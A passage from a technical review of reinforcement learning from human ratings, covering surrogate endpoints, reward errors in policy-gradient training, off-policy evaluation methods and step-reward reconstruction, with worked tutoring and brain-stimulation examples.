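In the best-known example, the proxy was the frequency of extra heartbeats in people who had had a heart attack. Those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, and published its main results for them in 1991. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed in a preliminary test. Of the 755 patients who then received a drug, 63 died (8.3%) over an average of ten months, more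 than double the rate among the 743 who received a placebo, of whom 26 died (3.5%).

In *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013), the statistician Tyler VanderWeele showed that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions:

- The treatment harms people by a route that bypasses the surrogate. This probably happened in the heart trial, where 43 patients on the drugs died of heart-rhythm problems, compared with 16 on placebo.
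- Something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. A badly damaged heart can cause both extra beats and death, so removing the beats does not repair the heart.
- The treatment doesn't improve the surrogate in all the people who would benefit from such an improvement. A tutoring program might raise the points of students who gain nothing from it and lower the points of students who need the practice.

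The heart trial shows that a proxy can fail without a powerful optimiser. Doctors chose from a few drugs, rather than thousands of policies, and picked the ones that reduced the surrogate, extra heartbeats. The correlation came from comparing patients with each other, so it did not show what would happen when a drug changed the heartbeat.

### Errors that do no harm, or even help

A reward can also contain many errors and still train a good policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which errors matter when a language model learns by policy gradient, the standard method of making well-rewarded answers more likely in small steps. In the simplest version of their model, the push towards an answer is

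push = probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

An error usually does no harm if the wrongly scored answer still scores below average, because training makes that answer rarer anyway. Suppose the average is 0.5 and a bad answer gets 0.2 when it deserves 0. The model still moves away from it. (An exception is when the answer is actually the best one.)

An error in the reward can help training when it lowers the score of a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a 1% chance of appearing, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a 10% chance, and all the others are worth −1. The average reward is −0.8. Training pushes the model towards each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average. The push is 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 for the best answer and 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 for the mediocre one, about nine times as strong.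 The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, which leaves it little chance to discover the best one. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the model moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect in a real language model that had to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, the model could end up learning only that one with half points, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases, half points succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

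This kind of help speeds up learning, but only if the model eventually finds the best answer. In medicine, a reward that scored every moderately good treatment as a failure would be dangerous if the policy never found a better one.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very rare answers have almost no effect, whereas rare errors caused most of the damage in the envelope-sampling results. These findings are compatible because they cover different amounts of training. In Shang and colleagues' proof, an error stays harmless only if the answer's probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training continues. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training runs to completion, which gives the model time to make a rare answer common.

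Accuracy is a poor test of a reward. Developers often measure it by counting how often a reward model ranks a preferred answer above the others, which treats every mistake as equally bad. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with the improvement after training. They also tried a modified accuracy that ignores mistakes when all the rejected answers score below the language model's average. This usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some cases. The "true" scores came from another reward model, so the correlation with human judgement could be even weaker.

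The same reward can work well for one model and badly for another, depending on what each model already tends to do and how long it trains. Before training, designers can at least look at the outputs that the reward scores highest and ask people about them, since training will make those outputs more common.

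## How can old records predict how people would rate a new policy?

Trying a new policy on people is the surest way to learn how they would rate it, but it can be slow or unsafe. The four patients in the Duke study tested policies only once a month, and clinicians may want evidence that a policy works before they let it control a brain implant. Gao, Feng and colleagues describe a cycle in which they record sessions at one visit and train several new policies before the next. They then use all the old records to estimate how well each policy would do, and test the most promising ones when the patient returns.

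A university course takes a semester to produce one set of results, and each student can take it for the first time only once. People can also stop taking part. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that people may delete a health app that delivers its messages badly, after which the program gets no more data from them.

Off-policy evaluation uses old episodes, each ending with a single human return, to estimate the average human return of a target policy that nobody has tried.

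### Reweighting old episodes

Suppose the tutoring course has two exercises. The old policy gives a hint on each exercise half the time, and the new one would give one 80% of the time. The records contain one episode for each of the four possible combinations of hint and no hint.

| Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Rating | Chance under old policy | Chance under new policy | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
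| Hint | Hint | 8 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 20.48 |
| Hint | No hint | 6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 3.84 |
| No hint | Hint | 5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 3.20 |
| No hint | No hint | 3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The average rating is 5.5, but the new policy would produce the best-rated kind of episode much more often. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each rating by a weight, which is the episode's chance under the new policy divided by its chance under the old one. The weighted ratings in the last column add up to 28, and dividing by the four episodes gives an estimate of 7.0.

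The evaluator doesn't need to know how students respond to hints. The probability of an episode under a policy π combines the policy's choices with the environment's responses:

P(episode) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …

For the behaviour policy β, only the choice terms differ. The environment's terms therefore cancel when we divide one probability by the other, which leaves

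w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / β(a₀ | s₀)] · [π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] · …

Multiplying each episode's probability under β by w turns it into the probability under π, so

average Gᴴ under π = average of (w · Gᴴ) under β

The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy would take, because no weight can make up for episodes that never occur. This requirement can be hard to meet in brain stimulation, where the trained policies always choose the same amplitude in a given state. The records may therefore never include the exact amplitude a new policy would choose.

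The estimate of 7.0 is exact here only because each kind of episode occurs as often as expected. If the records had two episodes with hints on both exercises and none without hints, the estimate would be 12, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which gives 7.5 for the same records. It is slightly biased in small samples but usually much less noisy.

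### The problem of long episodes

Every extra step multiplies the weight by another ratio. The next table extends the example to the 12 problems of the North Carolina State course and the 300 steps of a short stimulation session.

| Steps | Largest weight (hints every time) | Weight with hints half the time | Chance of hints every time under old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 1 in 4 |
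| 12 | 281 | 0.07 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 300 | about 10⁶¹ | about 10⁻²⁹ | about 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode. Nearly all long episodes have weights close to zero, and extremely rare ones have weights large enough to keep the average right. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove that under mild conditions the weighted return of an episode shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer, while its variance grows exponentially. An estimate near zero may therefore provide no information about the policy.

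Even 12 steps can be too many for old records to predict ratings reliably. The new policy would give hints at all 12 steps in 7% of its episodes. If the 1,148 students from the first four years had used the old policy in this example, there would be only about a one-in-four chance that any of them got hints at all 12 steps.

Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible estimates, but with very long episodes it mostly returns the rating of whichever episode got the largest weight. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the method can need about 2ᴴ episodes of H steps to reduce its squared error by a constant factor. Choosing a target policy closer to the old one helps, but may not be enough for long episodes. If the new policy gave hints 55% of the time, the largest weight would be about 3 for 12 steps and still more than 10¹²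 for 300.

### Four other methods and what a single rating does to them

Four other families of methods try to reduce the noise, and they work best with a reward at every step. To use them with a single rating, an evaluator can set the human reward to zero at every step except the last, which gets the whole rating. Gao and colleagues call this "rescale". (If later rewards count for less, the evaluator must first scale the rating up. With γ at 0.99, an 8 at the end of 300 steps becomes about 161.)

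To see what this loses, suppose we could observe the hidden contributions in the two-exercise example. The first exercise adds 4.5 to the rating with a hint and 1.5 without one. The second adds 3.5 with a hint and 1.5 without one. Adding one contribution from each exercise gives the four ratings in the first table.

**Per-decision importance sampling** multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later choices can't affect earlier rewards. The first exercise's contribution therefore gets a weight of 1.6 or 0.4 instead of the full product. Like plain importance sampling, the method needs the behaviour policy's probabilities. Gao and colleagues prove that it is at least as precise as rescale if the immediate human rewards are not negative on average and episodes with larger weights also tend to have larger weighted rewards. Without such conditions it can do worse. In a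 two-step problem constructed by Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, its variance was 0.24, against 0.12 for plain importance sampling. If the whole rating comes on the last step, it is identical to plain importance sampling, because the only reward gets the full product of ratios.

**Density-ratio methods**, or DICE (distribution correction estimation), avoid the product. They estimate how much more often the target policy would be in a given state and take a given action, and they multiply the reward at that step by this ratio:

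estimate = average of [d_π(s, a) / d_β(s, a)] · r

Here d is the occupancy measure. In the example, the ratio is 1.6 for a hint and 0.4 for no hint on both exercises. If the ratios stay bounded, the variance grows only with the square of the number of steps. These methods don't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, but they need a state that records everything relevant.

A single rating makes this requirement much harder to meet. If the state at the second exercise doesn't show whether the first came with a hint, the estimate is

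(1.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 + 1.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3) / 4 = 6.1

This estimate is too low because it ignores the extra hints on the first exercise. Adding the first choice to the state fixes the error, but the ratio for two hints then becomes 1.6 × 1.6, and the method is again importance sampling. In the stimulation study, the state held only the last ten beta readings, which cover 20 seconds of a session.

**Fitted Q-evaluation** (FQE) learns a function Q(s, a), the expected total from this step onwards if the program takes action a now and then follows the target policy. It fits Q so that

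Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · Q(next state, target policy's next action)

This method uses no weights, but it needs enough records of similar situations to learn Q. Because the whole rating comes at the last step, the method must work backwards from there. Episodes with a hint on the second exercise average a rating of 6.5, and the others average 4.5. If the state leaves out the first choice, the method predicts 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 6.1, the same wrong answer as before. In a 300-step session, it also has to pass the rating back through hundreds of approximate predictions.

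**Doubly robust estimation** starts from a prediction like this and corrects it with weighted errors. If V(s) is the average of Q over the target policy's actions, the estimate from one episode is

V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ · w₀:ₜ · [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

where w₀:ₜ is the product of ratios up to step t. In the example, the forgetful prediction is 1.5 points too low when the first exercise came with a hint and 1.5 too high when it didn't. The weighted errors average 0.9, which raises the estimate from 6.1 to the correct 7.0. The method is right on average if either the weights or Q is right. But a single rating makes Q harder to learn, and in long episodes the huge weights multiply whatever errors remain.

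The table compares the methods on the example when the state leaves out the first choice. The variance is per episode, for large samples, so a variance of 62 gives a standard error of about 0.8 rating points with 100 episodes.

| Method | Human reward used | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the new policy | Final rating | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| Importance sampling | Final rating | 7.0 | 62 |
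| Weighted importance sampling | Final rating | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | Step contributions | 7.0 | 35 |
| Density ratios | Step contributions | 7.0 | 17 |
| Density ratios | Final rating | 6.1 | 22 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Final rating | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Doubly robust | Final rating | 7.0 | 3.4 |

Weighted importance sampling works very well for two-step episodes, but its weights become extreme in long ones. Density-ratio methods and fitted Q-evaluation can handle long episodes, but if the state leaves out something that affects the rating, more data won't remove the resulting error.

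Records with only one number per episode can still be useful. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study the related problem of learning a good policy from them. They assume that the outcome is a sum of contributions from each step, that the state is adequate, and that the records cover what the best policy would do. For a rating on a fixed scale, their result implies that the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of steps. Sessions of 300 steps would need about 625 times as many records as sessions of 12 steps, but this growth is far slower than exponential. If the outcome is not a sum, the number needed can grow exponentially. For example, if students are satisfied only when every exercise went well, any method may need about 2ᴴ episodes for sessions of H steps.

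### Filling in the earlier steps with environmental rewards

Gao and colleagues test a second workaround, "fusion", which uses the environmental rewards as the human rewards for every step but the last. The last step gets whatever reward makes the total equal the human return. For example, with γ = 1, if a student earns 7 points before the last exercise and rates the course 8, the last step gets a reward of 1.

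Fusion should help when the environmental rewards resemble the hidden contributions, because it then moves part of the rating to the steps that produced it. In the two-exercise example, suppose a hint on the first exercise helps the student earn one point she would otherwise miss. Per-decision importance sampling then has a variance of 55, compared with 62 for rescale. If the program instead loses a point for giving that hint, the variance of per-decision importance sampling is 71.

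The stimulation reward is poorly suited to fusion because it consists only of penalties. One of patient 2's policies had an average environmental return of −153 and a human return of 166. If we ignore discounting, the last step would have to contribute about 318 points to cancel the penalties and reach the human return, but under Rescale it would contribute only 166.

The next table averages the published results over the four patients. The errors are probably not on the same scale as the human returns, so they are meaningful only when compared with each other.

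| Method | Error, rescale | Error, fusion | Rank correlation, rescale | Rank correlation, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Doubly robust | 1.12 | 2.05 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Density ratios | 2.28 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Fusion had larger errors in 14 of 16 comparisons, which supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion that it generally does worse here. The rankings don't support that conclusion, because fusion ranked the policies better in eight comparisons and worse in seven, with one tie. Fusion may therefore be no worse for choosing a policy. In the tutoring study, where points and test gains were almost unrelated, neither workaround was consistently better. Gao and colleagues' own method is designed to reconstruct the hidden contributions instead.

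### When mood or illness influenced the recorded actions

Importance sampling assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and the rating. Suppose a human tutor chose the hints in the old records and could see each student's mood, which nobody recorded. The tutor gave cheerful students hints on 60% of exercises and gloomy students hints on 40%. Suppose also that hints have no effect, and that cheerful students rate any course 8 and gloomy ones 4. If there are equally many of each, every policy would get an average rating of 6.

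After one exercise, the students who got a hint have an average rating of 6.4, because 60% of them are cheerful. After 12 exercises, a student who got a hint every time is almost certainly cheerful, with odds of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. Importance sampling would predict a rating of 7.97 for a policy that always gives hints and 4.03 for one that never does. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct these predictions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to show that the distortion can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

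Records from an automated policy are safer to use if they include everything the program used to choose its actions. Suppose tired students make mistakes and the program then gives them easier exercises. Importance sampling can account for this because the mistakes are on record. Density ratios and fitted Q-evaluation can still go wrong if the state omits earlier mistakes that would have shown that a student was tired.

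Even automated records can omit causes of the outcomes they record. The North Carolina State program used different policies in different academic years, so a weaker class or a harder test in one year could look like an effect of that year's policy. Gazi and colleagues also warn that the people in a new deployment may differ from those in the old records.

Evaluators can't correct for a cause they didn't record, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden causes can multiply the odds of choosing one action over another by at most a number Γ (capital gamma). In the mood example, the odds of a hint are 1.5 for cheerful students and 0.67 for gloomy ones, so Γ is 2.25. For a given Γ, the evaluator calculates the lowest and highest average return that the policy could have. A narrow range means the estimate is trustworthy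 despite hidden causes within that limit, as the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, while a wide one means the evaluator needs better data. Namkoong and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible Γ by asking the people who made the recorded decisions.

When hidden causes can influence every decision, the range is usually too wide to be useful, so Namkoong and colleagues developed a method for cases where hidden causes influence only one decision. In their sepsis simulation, unrecorded illnesses affected the first decision, whether to give antibiotics, and later treatment depended only on recorded measurements. The true Γ was 5. Their method could distinguish the policies with and without antibiotics up to a Γ of 5.6, while a simpler calculation failed above 1.75. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses sharp bounds,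 the narrowest that the data and the assumed limit allow, to choose a policy.

### Estimating from logged rankings

Developers of language models often have rankings instead of ratings. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) use people's rankings of an old model's answers to estimate how well a new model would agree with people. The old model produced an ordered list of answers to each prompt, and people reordered it by preference. Agreement here means how often a model's first answer is the one that people prefer from its list.

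Ordinary importance sampling would weight each list by the probability of its exact order, and seven answers have 5,040 possible orders. Bhargava and colleagues assume that people's preferences depend on which answers they see but not on the order, so their method, SetIPS, can ignore the old order. For each prompt, it calculates how likely the new model is to put people's favourite first. If people ranked every possible answer and the new model gives their favourite a probability of 0.3, that prompt counts as 0.3, and the calculation uses no weights.

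If the list contains only some of the possible answers, SetIPS also weights each set of answers by how much more often the new model would produce it. The published formula for this is wrong because it divides the favourite's probability by the total probability of the answers on the list. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the list contains A and B. The formula implies that A comes first in 83% of such lists. But the paper's rule draws answers one at a time without repeats, so A then B has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.100, and B then A has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.056. A therefore comes first in only 64% of such lists. This makes SetIPS biased for partial lists, although the paper claims to prove that it is unbiased. Adding up the probabilities of the possible orders would correct the error.

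Bhargava and colleagues tested the methods on 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven answers from various language models. They treated Phi-3 as the old model and mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3 as the new ones. SetIPS had the smallest error for lists of more than two answers, and ordinary importance sampling had the largest error at every list length. A fitted model of preferences did well for lists of two, but mainly because most pairs were close to a tie, so a constant guess of 50% would have been nearly right. In simulations where the fitted model was badly wrong, its estimates were less accurate than those of the weighting methods.

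The test used only the probabilities that the two models assigned to existing answers. The rankings in Nectar came from GPT-4, not from people.

Agreement with people's favourite can also be a poor measure of quality when models produce different lists. A model that lists two equally excellent answers scores 50%, because people prefer each half the time, while a model that ranks a mediocre answer above a terrible one scores close to 100%. Ratings from 1 to 10 would show which model is better.

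## Does reconstructing step-by-step human rewards improve the estimates?

Reconstructing step-by-step rewards usually improves the estimates, but not the choice of policy. Gao and colleagues developed a method that splits each human return into a reward for every step and then runs a standard estimator on the result. In most of their tests, the method brought the estimates closer to the measured human returns and ranked the policies better than the two workarounds, rescale and fusion. For patients and students, though, it was no better at picking the best policy. Gao and colleagues also had no way to check the step rewards against what people felt at each step.

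### How the method works

In the first stage, a neural network called an encoder reads an episode step by step and compresses everything so far into a short list of numbers, the encoding z. A second network, the decoder, tries to reproduce the episode from the encodings. It predicts the state and environmental reward at each step and, from the last encoding, the human return. Training maximises the average of

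log p(Gᴴ | z_T) + Σ log p(sₜ | zₜ) + Σ log p(rₜ₋₁ | zₜ) − D₀ − Σ Dₜ

The first three terms increase as the decoder gives more probability to the recorded human return, states and environmental rewards. The D terms are penalties that measure how far one probability distribution is from another. D₀ keeps the first encoding close to a standard bell curve, and each later Dₜ keeps an encoding close to what the model predicts from the previous encoding and action. Without these penalties, the encoder could give every episode its own arbitrary code, and similar situations might not get similar encodings.

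In the second stage, another network divides up the human return. It reads the whole episode forwards and backwards, along with the human return, and outputs a reward r̂ for each step. It can't learn from the true immediate human rewards, so Gao and colleagues instead maximise the average over all episodes of

log p(Σ γᵗr̂ₜ = Gᴴ) − C · Σ Lₜ

The first term makes the discounted step rewards add up to the human return. By itself it would settle very little, because any total can be split in infinitely many ways. The second term narrows the choice by penalising step rewards that don't fit similar moments in the records, and C sets the strength of the penalty. For each step, the method finds the K steps with the most similar encodings and looks up the human returns of the episodes they came from. With j running over those episodes, the penalty is

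Lₜ = −Σⱼ log p(r̂ₜ = (1 − γ)Gᴴⱼ)

The factor 1 − γ converts a total into a constant reward per step, since a reward of c at every step forever has a discounted total of c/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, a rating of 8 becomes 0.08 per step. If a step has three neighbours, from episodes rated 8, 8 and 5, the penalty pulls its reward towards about 0.07.

This conversion is accurate only for long episodes. The discounted sum of 0.08 per step is 7.6 over 300 steps, which is close to the rating, but only 0.9 over 12 steps. So in a short course the two parts of the objective conflict, and C determines the trade-off between them.

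The penalty also reflects how good the episodes with similar moments were, not what the moment added, so an unpleasant adjustment that happens mostly in successful sessions would get a high reward. As the formulas are written, a step's encoding includes earlier actions but not the action taken at that step, so an exercise with a hint and one without can count as the same moment.

In the third stage, any standard estimator can use the step rewards in place of environmental rewards. *HOPE* had already used similar episodes to fill in step rewards, but without this kind of encoding.

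### What the theorem covers

Gao and colleagues' proof that per-decision importance sampling is at least as precise as rescale uses the true immediate human rewards and two assumptions:

- The average immediate human reward is not negative at any step.
- For each step t and every later step k, the weight w₀:ₖ is positively correlated with the weighted reward rᴴₜ · w₀:ₖ.

Gao and colleagues consider the first assumption easy to meet because people usually give positive ratings. But a positive total can include steps with negative rewards, as when a patient rates a session 7 despite an unpleasant start. With test gains, even the total can be negative. Adding a constant to every return can make the negative ones positive, but importance sampling also multiplies that constant by the weights, which can add noise.

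The second assumption can fail when the new policy strongly favours actions that people dislike. In the earlier two-exercise example, it would fail if going without a hint on the first exercise added more than about ten times as much to the rating as getting one. Gao and colleagues expect the assumption to hold in practice because clinicians screen out risky policies. The theorem is still least dependable for bad policies, which evaluators most need to recognise.

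The theorem also doesn't cover reconstructed rewards. In the same example, the new policy's true average rating is 7.0, and students who get two hints give an 8. The table shows three ways to divide the ratings and the per-decision estimate each would give with unlimited records.

| How the ratings are divided | An 8 becomes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 4.5 + 3.5 | 7.0 |
| The average rating, plus the change in the predicted rating after each exercise | 5.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 | 7.0 |
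| Equal shares | 4.0 + 4.0 | 6.7 |

The middle row gives the right estimate, even though its numbers are far from the true contributions, because the first exercise's share depends only on what has happened up to that point. With equal shares, it also depends on whether the second exercise came with a hint. Per-decision importance sampling adjusts that share only for the first choice, so it leaves out some of the benefit of the extra hints later. Gao and colleagues' network takes the whole episode and the final rating as input, so it can have the same error.

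The middle row follows *RUDDER* (2018), which trains policies on delayed rewards by crediting each step with the change in the expected total. Gao and colleagues reject such methods for evaluation, arguing that the methods do not preserve the returns of imperfect policies. That objection seems too broad, because the split in the table adds up to the right rating for every episode and gives the right estimate for an imperfect policy.

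*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) takes another approach, fitting step rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It picks a random set I of the episode's T steps, scales up their rewards and compares the result with the real return:

loss = [return − (T / |I|) · Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ)]²

For a session of 300 steps, it might add up the rewards of 30 steps and multiply the sum by ten. This restriction would rule out the equal shares in the table. Gao and colleagues did not compare their method with either of these alternatives.

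### Results for students

In the tutoring study, reconstruction with per-decision importance sampling had a mean error of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for fusion and 0.77 for rescale. Its rank correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for fusion and 0.40 for rescale. But its regret was higher, at 0.41 compared with 0.36 for both workarounds. On average, the policy chosen with reconstruction had a test gain 41% below the best.

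The next table compares reconstruction with whichever workaround did better on each measure.

| Estimator | Error, workaround | Error, reconstruction | Rank, workaround | Rank, reconstruction | Regret, workaround | Regret, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
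| Density ratios | 2.33 | 1.01 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Errors fell and rankings improved for all four estimators, but regret improved only for density ratios. The lowest regret in the study, 0.28 with a standard error of 0.19, came from the first-stage model alone, which predicts the human return directly and uses no step rewards.

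At least one of the published correlation and regret figures for importance sampling must be wrong. With four policies, a ranking that puts the wrong one first can't have a correlation above 0.8. The correlation averaged 0.80 with a standard error of 0.09, so at least one run must have exceeded 0.8, which means it ranked the policies perfectly and had zero regret. Yet regret averaged 0.41 with a standard error of 0.04, which is far too small if one run had none.

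### Results for patients

The next table averages the published brain-stimulation results over the four estimators for each patient.

| Patient | Error, rescale | Error, reconstruction | Rank, rescale | Rank, reconstruction | Regret, rescale | Regret, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 8.0% | 9.0% |
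| 3 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 4.8% | 3.5% |

Reconstruction had a lower error than rescale in 15 of the 16 combinations of patient and estimator, and a better ranking in 14. Its error was higher only for patient 1 with density ratios, where it rose from 0.45 to 0.87. Regret fell in five combinations, rose in six and stayed the same in five.

Gao and colleagues attribute the similar regrets to the clinicians' screening, which left several policies with almost the same human return, so choosing the wrong one reduced the return only slightly. This is plausible, but it also makes the rankings harder to interpret. Fitted Q-evaluation with reconstruction reached a rank correlation of 0.93 for patient 2, but that patient's best five policies had human returns within 4.3% of each other, so part of their order may be due to chance.

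The published regrets are doubtful. Patient 2's sixth policy was 58% below the best, so the average regret over three runs would be at least 19% if any run chose that policy and at most 4.3% if none did. But all the published regrets for reconstruction with this patient are 8% or 10%, which is impossible with the published returns and formula. Gao and colleagues may have calculated them on another scale. The margins of error for regret are also identical to those for mean error in all 52 published results, which looks like a copying mistake.

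### Results without people

The third test used the simulated task with questions about an unseen picture. No people took part, and the "human return" was how much the answers helped another program pick out the right picture. Across the eight target policies, the correlation between the human return and the environmental return was 0.61 (Pearson) and 0.69 (Spearman). Without one very poor policy, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.29.

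| Estimator | Error, rescale | Error, reconstruction | Rank, rescale | Rank, reconstruction | Regret, rescale | Regret, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Density ratios | 0.25 | 0.11 | −0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

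Here reconstruction also reduced regret, perhaps because the unscreened policies ranged from useless to very good. Similarity among the policies can't explain the tutoring result, though, because choosing the wrong policy there lost 41% of the test gain.

### Few policies and few runs

A random ordering of the four tutoring policies would have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six. Ranking six policies per patient is a better test, but six is still few. The gains appear with several estimators and in all four patients, which makes pure luck less likely. However, the four estimators use the same records and reconstructed rewards, so their results aren't independent.

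Gao and colleagues repeated each calculation with three random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. The margins of error cover only the variation between these runs, not how results might differ with other students, sessions or target policies. The measured returns are also uncertain, since each tutoring policy had only about 35 students.

### Are these the rewards people felt?

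Better estimates don't show that the step rewards match people's experience. Suppose we lower every student's reward for the first exercise by one point and raise their reward for the second by one. With γ = 1, every total stays the same, and so does the estimated average of any policy. We therefore couldn't tell from the total whether a student loved the first exercise or barely tolerated it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "partial identifiability" for cases where several rewards are equally plausible given the feedback. The neighbour penalty selects one of them by assumption, not from evidence about how anyone felt.

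Sometimes no true step-by-step contributions exist. Suppose a student likes consistency and gives an 8 if both exercises come with a hint or neither does, and a 4 otherwise. No fixed values for giving or withholding a hint on each exercise add up to these ratings. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves one condition under which such values exist. The total reward is a sum of step rewards if a policy that looks only at the current state can produce each trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward. For this student, the policy would have to remember whether the first exercise had a hint. Gao and colleagues' network could still output two numbers that add up to each rating, but those numbers wouldn't be contributions in any useful sense.

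Evidence from within the episode would help. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) uses implicit feedback from individual moments in a conversation to divide up a person's single judgement of the whole. The stimulation study has some data of this kind, because the patients' smartwatches recorded tremor throughout each session. Gao and colleagues could reconstruct step rewards from the tremor total alone and compare them with the times when the patient was shaking.

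### Choosing a policy for a new student

Reconstruction helps to estimate how a policy would do on average, but the best policy on average may be wrong for a particular person. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, try to choose a policy for each new student or patient from the first observation alone. Their method, First-Glance Off-Policy Selection (FPS), sorts people in the old records into subgroups by their first logs and generates extra artificial episodes for each subgroup. It then estimates how much each policy would gain over the old one:

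gain = average of (w · G − G) within the subgroup

Here w is the usual importance weight and G is the return. A new student gets the policy with the highest estimated gain for the most similar subgroup. Some of the same researchers worked on FPS, but it does not reconstruct step rewards. It uses the test gain as a single reward at the end.

Gao, Yang and colleagues evaluated FPS on the same tutoring data, using the earlier students' records to choose policies for the final group. FPS found four subgroups. The table shows the average test gain under the policies it chose, with 95% intervals. The figures are presumably percentages, because the gain as defined can't exceed 1.

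| Subgroup | Students in the final group | Gain with FPS | Gain with existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 17.7 (−1.7 to 37.1) | About the same |
| 2 | 92 | 13.6 (−5.2 to 32.4) | About the same |
| 3, rushed between questions | 12 | 24.0 (10.2 to 37.7) | −11.7 (−18.1 to −5.3) |
| 4, overused hints | 6 | 31.7 (10.1 to 53.3) | −19.9 (−72.1 to 32.4) |

The paper reports that FPS improved learning outcomes by 208% over the instructors' policy and by 136% over existing selection methods. The advantage over existing methods comes from subgroups 3 and 4, which together had 18 students.

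Even those 18 students didn't all get the policy FPS would have chosen, because the tutoring system assigned policies at random for fairness and the researchers only tracked FPS's choices. The results therefore seem to rest on the students whose assigned policy happened to match. With four equally common policies, that would be about three students in subgroup 3 and one or two in subgroup 4. This is very little evidence that struggling students need a different policy, though the idea may be right.

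FPS also did well in a sepsis simulation with three candidate policies, where the reward was 1 for survival and discharge and −1 for death. With 5,000 recorded patients, the policies it chose had an average return of 0.149, compared with 0.121 to 0.123 for the other methods. With 10,000, it barely led weighted importance sampling, 0.130 to 0.129. FPS may help mainly when records are scarce, but the differences are too small and uneven to be sure.

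A simulator allows a fairer comparison than a classroom because every policy can be tested on the same patient. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on one patient's records, on similar patients' records and on everyone's records, testing them all on the same simulated patient.

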